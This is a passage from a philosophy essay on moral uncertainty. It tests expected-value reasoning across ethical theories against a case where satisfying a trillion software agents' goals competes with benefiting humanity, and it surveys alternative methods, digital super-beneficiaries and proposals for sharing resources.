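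The standard case can resemble either example, depending on the numbers. In each row below, A has an expected value of 8 billion units and B has 10 billion.

| Credence in the desire theory | Number of agents | Chance that option B benefits nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 trillion | 90 per cent |
| 0.01 | 10 trillion | 99 per cent |
| 0.000001 | 100 quadrillion | 99.9999 per cent |

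Someone who accepts B in the first two rows and refuses it in the last rejects expected value only for tiny probabilities, so a repair limited to those cases would satisfy her.

Greaves and Ord give two reasons for thinking their own scenarios, such as reducing the risk of extinction, are more like insurance. First, an honest enquirer should probably have a credence of at least 1 per cent in the Total View or its close relatives. Second, the recommended actions are not repugnant, since most people already think that human extinction would be very bad and that settling space would be at worst neutral.

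Greaves and Ord are less confident about what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the Total View, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better. Expected value across theories has a similar implication for anyone with the slightest credence in the Total View. This is because the happy population is usually only modestly better on rival theories, while the advantage of the larger one on the Total View grows without limit. They think this result may well resemble the mugging, though they find it easier to believe than the original conclusion, since a person could rank the larger population higher as a bet without believing that it is better.

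Only half of their defence applies to the standard case. A credence of 0.1 in the desire theory is reasonable, and even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that the agents' goals count under it, the combined probability would be 0.001, far higher than in the mugger's case. But choosing B goes against a strong conviction that people should come before unfeeling software, whereas the choices in their scenarios go against only mild preferences. They also concede that it is not unreasonable to think that even their realistic scenarios refute the use of expected value across theories.

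One local repair is for her to ignore any theory with a credence below one in a million, but this has its own difficulties. The rule makes no difference in the standard case. But if she divides the desire theory into 200,000 equally likely versions, each has a credence of one in 2 million, and she ignores them all. She would then choose A because of how finely she had divided the theory, though her total credence in it had not changed.

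### How much one would want an option if a theory were true

In the standard method, a person fills in the table of values by asking how much value each theory assigns to each option. Makins traces swamping to this question. He thinks she should instead ask how much she would desire the option on the supposition that the theory was true, then weight her answers by her credences and add them up as before.

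His example is a lottery winner deciding whether to give money to an effective malaria charity or to close relatives. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view, on which the charity is worth 1,000 and the family 10, and 0.6 in a view that gives special weight to relatives, on which the charity is worth 40 and the family 60. The charity's expected value is 424 and the family's is 40, although she thinks the view favoring relatives is more likely. On Makins's proposal, she does not have to use the figure of 1,000. Even if she were convinced of the impartial view, she might still care a great deal about her family, and her desire to give to the charity might be only a little stronger.

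In the standard case, suppose she would want option A equally on either theory, and count that desire as 1. She has no desire for B supposing hedonism is true. If she would want B d times as much as A supposing the desire theory is true, B's expected desirability is 0.1 × d, so B wins only if d is more than 10. With a trillion agents, B is 12.5 times as valuable as A on the desire theory. But her desire for B need not keep growing with the number of agents. If it never exceeds ten times her desire for A, she will never prefer B.

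The proposal also avoids the need for an exchange rate between theories, because all the numbers measure the strength of one person's desires. She can include moral views that contain no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, by supposing that lying is forbidden and asking how much she would then want to lie. The philosopher Richard Bradley has doubted whether one can compare desires across different suppositions. Makins answers that people do this with beliefs all the time, for instance when they compare the probability of rain in London, given rain in Leeds, with the probability that someone has tuberculosis, given a positive test.

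He says explicitly that his cure works because people care about things other than morality. Instrumental rationality, the skill of pursuing one's ends effectively, does not require any particular degree of commitment to morality. Swamping will still affect someone whose desires match the stakes on each theory. It will also affect everyone if moral judgements always provide an overriding motive to act on them, a view called strong motivational internalism. He replies that a person with such extreme desires has little reason to complain when those desires determine her choice.

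But the person in the standard case cares only about total welfare. If the desire theory is true, she wants B 12.5 times as much as A, so Makins's method gives her the same answer as before. Makins has explained why ordinary people can refuse B without being irrational, but the reductio was about whether refusing is a moral mistake.

### Other ways of deciding

The simplest alternative to expected value is My Favourite Theory, the rule that one should act on whichever theory one thinks most likely. She would then follow hedonism and choose A, however many agents there were. One of Greaves and Ord's objections is that the rule depends on how one counts theories. Hedonists disagree about, for example, how to weigh a pleasure's intensity against its duration. If she divides her credence of 0.9 equally among ten versions of hedonism, each has 0.09, and the desire theory becomes her favourite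 at 0.1. She would then choose B as soon as there were more than 80 billion agents, a tenth of the number that expected value requires. The rule also gives her no reason to find out what other theories imply, even those she thinks almost as likely.

Some philosophers hold that a person should act on the true theory, whatever she believes. Swamping cannot arise on this view, but the view gives no guidance to someone who is unsure which theory is true. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that moral beliefs do matter, because what is rational for a person depends on what she believes about the value of her options. He means value that does not depend on her desires, so his account of rationality conflicts with the one behind Makins's proposal.

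Tarsney also defends what he calls content-based aggregation. The content of the theories should determine how a person compares and combines them, including the deeper claims that explain why each theory assigns the values it does. In the standard case, this approach probably supports human anchoring, since both theories evaluate the same human lives, and B would then win with a trillion agents. But it could also affect whether the agents' goals count. If a person finds the desire theory plausible because she thinks things have value only when they matter to someone, she has to ask whether anything matters to these agents. Content-based aggregation is not designed to stop swamping, and some pairs of theories may have too little in common for it to compare them.

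A moral parliament is a more reliable defence, because hedonists with 90 per cent of the seats could reject B however many agents there were. Dividing hedonism into ten versions would not change this if their delegates voted together. If resources could be divided, the delegates might agree to spend a tenth of them on the agents. With a trillion agents, and returns proportional to spending, this would be worth 7.2 billion units on hedonism, a tenth less than the 8 billion from option A, but 17.2 billion on the desire theory, more than twice as much as A.

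| Approach | Choice with a trillion agents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with human anchoring | B | A tiny credence can decide if the stakes are high enough |
| Makins's suppositional desires | A, unless she would want B more than ten times as much as A if the desire theory were true | No help to someone who cares only about welfare |
| Favourite theory | A | Depends on how one counts theories, and ignores stakes |
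| Parliament of theories | A, or a tenth of the resources for the agents | The majority can ignore any stakes |
| Content-based aggregation | Probably B | May not be able to compare every pair of theories |

### Absurd beneficiaries

Someone who found B unacceptable at a credence of 1 will look for the fault in the desire theory, and the prime-printing program is the obvious case to cite. Shulman and Bostrom explain why such cases are hard to exclude. Attributing preferences to a machine does not require controversial assumptions about consciousness. Some desire theorists exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns, and others count only preferences that the subject endorses or that come with emotions. But Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet such requirements, for example by having close analogues of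 human preferences for love and achievement and satisfying them in virtual reality.

Hedonists have a version of this problem too. Nozick imagined utility monsters, beings that gain much more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. Utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize total welfare, seems to require that we sacrifice ourselves to them. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. They distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status.

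Shulman and Bostrom describe many ways for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries, and several do not depend on the desire theory. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain could have a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also feel pleasures more intense than any human can. They suggest that evolution made human pains stronger than human pleasures because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a few seconds in a fire, while no single meal matters that much. Engineers would have no reason to preserve this imbalance. Objective list theories face the same problem, since a digital mind might have more knowledge, greater achievements or deeper friendships than any human.

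Suppose the agents in the standard case were conscious and gained 0.1 unit of pleasure from option B for every year they experienced. If they ran at the speed of a human brain, B would need about 80 billion of them to match A under hedonism over one calendar year. If they ran a thousand times as fast, it would need only about 80 million. With more than that, a person certain of hedonism would have to put the agents before humanity.

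Hedonism and the desire theory differ in who benefits. We can at least recognize a trillion joyful minds as beings whose lives go well, but it is hard to see what a trillion programs would gain from printing primes. This is a good reason to doubt the most permissive desire theories, but a weaker reason to reject theories that require genuine attraction or emotion, because their beneficiaries would be more like us.

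### Insects, microbes and artificial minds

Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, shows that hedonism has similar implications even without advanced technology. He assumes classical utilitarianism, on which we should maximize total pleasure minus pain. An ant probably feels much less than a human, if it feels anything. But if a very large population of ants would have more total pleasure than a smaller population of humans, creating the ants is better, all else equal. Sebo calls this the rebugnant conclusion, after Parfit's repugnant conclusion.

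Swamping can occur even with plausible numbers. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) put the number of insects at about 10 billion billion. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined capacity is about 1,250 times that of 8 billion humans. Even if the chance that insects have this capacity is only 10 per cent, they outweigh humanity in expectation by 125 to 1.

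Sebo extends the argument to beings that are very unlikely to feel anything, such as microbes, and calls the result Pascal's bugging. A large enough population of them has more expected welfare than any given human population, provided each has some chance of feeling and some capacity for welfare if it does. In Pascal's mugging, the doubt is about whether the benefit will arrive. Microbes certainly exist, and the doubt is about whether they have welfare, as it is for the agents in the standard case. Sebo thinks AI systems may eventually matter most, since a civilization that spread through space could probably support many more artificial minds than biological ones.

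Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory but might avoid some of them in practice, because we know little about how to improve an insect's life and because humanity's survival may be necessary for vast numbers of beings to live well in the distant future. This defence protects people mainly as a means to other beings' welfare, and it does not apply to the standard case, where the agents' goals are known and nothing depends on humanity's later achievements. Sebo's argument therefore does not refute option B, but it removes one reason for blaming the desire theory in particular. A hedonist who rejects that theory because it puts huge numbers of strange beings before people has to explain why the same objection does not count against hedonism.

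### Whether to stop adding up welfare

If hedonism and the desire theory have the same trouble, the cause may be that in these examples the decision-maker adds up welfare across individuals under both. Suppose she instead prefers whichever option gives some individual the largest benefit. Option A gives each human 1 unit and option B gives each agent 0.1 unit on the desire theory, so she prefers A at every M.

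This rule has a severe drawback: it implies that giving 1 unit to one person is better than giving 0.99 unit to each of 8 billion people. Almost everyone thinks that saving ten lives is better than saving one, and the natural explanation is that we should add up the benefits. The case for option A also depends on adding, since part of its appeal is that it helps 8 billion people.

A more moderate rule would add up only benefits that are large enough compared with the largest one at stake. If the cut-off were a quarter of the largest benefit, the agents would drop out, because each gains only a tenth as much as a human. But each of an agent's 10 goals is worth 0.01 unit, so an agent with 100 such goals would gain 1 unit, as much as a human, and would count. The rule also faces the difficulty Baker raised about caps on value. Unless the decision-maker is certain of the rule, the versions on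 which welfare adds up will determine the choice once M is large enough.

Giving up addition would not remove every threat to human welfare either, because a utility monster is a single individual. Shulman and Bostrom note that if welfare grows more slowly with a mind's size than the resources needed to build the mind, vast numbers of tiny minds give the most welfare for a given amount of resources, and if it grows faster, a few gigantic minds do. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the ideal turned out to be human size. If some future mind could gain 10 billion units from resources that would give humans 8 billion, it would outweigh them without any addition among agents.

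The standard case therefore depends on addition, but addition is probably not the mistake. Rejecting it would mean revising far more of ordinary morality than rejecting the idea that every goal of a software agent is a desire that matters.

### Whether to trust the intuition

The conclusion might instead be true. The people who reject it are human and would lose if others acted on it. Sebo lists self-interest, bias towards one's own species, attachment to the status quo and insensitivity to large numbers as reasons to expect some correct moral conclusions to seem implausible. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that a visitor from space with our science and our range of ethical views would give humans as much priority over everything else on Earth that might feel as a panel of human citizens would. They also find it suspiciously self-serving to say that humans are just above some threshold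 that puts them ahead of all other animals, but that no machine could be above a higher one.

The two authors agree that certain familiar principles, if correct, require us to give humanity much less priority. One is tempted to accept this result, while the other would rather revise the principles.

We can test how much of the resistance to option B comes from human bias by removing the humans from the example. Suppose option A benefits 8 billion members of an intelligent alien species who feel joy and pain, while option B still satisfies a trillion agents that feel nothing. Someone who now finds B easy to accept probably resisted it before only because she favored her own species. But many people would still hesitate, and partiality toward humans cannot be the reason. The burning cats case supports the same conclusion, since no human has anything to gain from protecting the cats.

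A preference for beings that feel might be a bias, since everyone who has considered the question has had feelings. But this suspicion alone settles little, because we could equally suspect someone who spends her life designing software agents of being too ready to see desires in them. The possible bias is a good reason to hold the preference less firmly, especially about numbers too large to imagine, but it gives us no reason to think that satisfying the agents' goals does them any good.

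### Better overall, but not required

A person can also accept that B is better but deny that she has to choose it, because Greaves and Ord use expected value only to rank outcomes. On many ethical views, she may keep what is hers, must not take what belongs to others, and owes more to those close to her than to strangers. Shulman and Bostrom note that on such views, giving away all one's own resources is admirable but not required, and giving away other people's may be forbidden.

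This reply is stronger for some choices than for others. She may be free to spend her own resources on option A, and she may be obliged to choose it if she is an official spending taxes that humans paid. But rights will not always favour humans. Many philosophers who believe in rights base them on the capacity for conscious reasoning about what to do, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that AI systems with at least as much of this capacity as humans would then deserve at least equal rights. Unconscious agents like those in the standard case would not qualify for rights on that basis.

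Shulman and Bostrom describe what equal treatment could mean if digital minds qualified for it. As the minds multiplied, an equal basic income would fall below what a human needs to survive. Equal votes would give them control of taxation and property law. Special ties might justify favouring humans, but we would also have such ties to digital minds that worked as our colleagues, advisers and assistants. They add that before claiming a privilege for our own kind, we should recall how often people have used similar claims to justify oppression.

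### Sharing resources

Shulman and Bostrom look for policies that are good from both points of view. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For maximizing total welfare, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that a tiny share would be an enormous fortune.

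Without that wealth, as in the standard case, 0.01 per cent of the resources would give each human only 0.0001 unit. Maximising expected value would not lead her to split the resources either. If she gives the agents a share s, with a trillion agents and proportional returns, the expected value is 8 billion + (2 billion × s), which is highest when the agents get everything. Sharing makes sense if humans benefit less and less from additional resources, or if she decides by bargaining among theories. Shulman and Bostrom offer several reasons for sharing, including hedging against moral error and avoiding conflict.

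Shulman and Bostrom think the greater difficulty is keeping such an agreement once digital minds greatly outnumber people. One proposal is to create a large majority of digital minds that have good lives and want to uphold the agreement. Another is to limit how fast digital minds reproduce. To check whether such limits are fair, they ask whether we would accept similar ones for humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would probably require parents to post a bond for each child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits. If people could copy themselves before an election, the copies might have to share one vote.

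They leave open whether it is wrong to design minds to consent to these arrangements. Doing this to human children would trouble many people. But programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and might be able to do so without creating the inner conflict that an engineered child could suffer.

Protecting AI systems need not require as great a sacrifice as option B. In *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems*, Shulman suggests that, as a bare minimum, we should not make AI systems work when they would prefer not to, or create ones that wish they had never existed. Someone with a small credence in the desire theory could support both measures without deciding whether a trillion agents outweigh humanity.

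### Judging a method by its answers

Choosing a normalization rule only because it favours option A, as anyone who finds option B unacceptable will be tempted to do, adds nothing to the case for A. Range normalization over the two options favours A, but adding the terrible option G makes B win again, so someone who wanted B could get that result by choosing which options to include. The rule needs independent support, such as a reason to think that the two theories are incomparable and should have equal influence.

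Examples can still count against a method, since there is little else to test one with. But someone who objects to swamping may object to the reasoning or only to who benefits, and swapping the beneficiaries can help her find out which. Imagine an alien who is 90 per cent confident in a theory on which humans have no welfare, perhaps because our brains lack a structure that hers has. She can give 1 unit each to 100 million of her own species or to 8 billion humans. She has a credence of 0.1 in a rival theory on which humans count as much as her own kind, so the expected total for humans is 800 million units, and by expected value she should help us. Most people would hope that she does, even though she is 90 per cent sure that it would be a waste.

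Someone who approves of the alien's choice but objects to option B needs to identify a difference between the two cases. One possible difference is that we know we have welfare, and so know that the alien's doubt is mistaken, but we don't know whether the agents have welfare. But the alien doesn't know whether humans have welfare, just as the person choosing between A and B doesn't know whether the agents do. If the only difference is that humans benefit in one case and lose in the other, the objection is no evidence against expected value.

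Pascal's mugging passes this test, because handing over the wallet seems foolish whoever the mugger promises to benefit. So does the plan that Gustafsson found to be worse in expectation on every theory, which counts against normalizing over the options at hand. Such objections are fair evidence against a method, and they are strongest where the credence is tiny or the method leads to a worse result on every theory. The standard case, with a credence of 0.1, has neither feature. Anyone who uses it against expected value should first check that B would trouble her less if she were certain of the desire theory.
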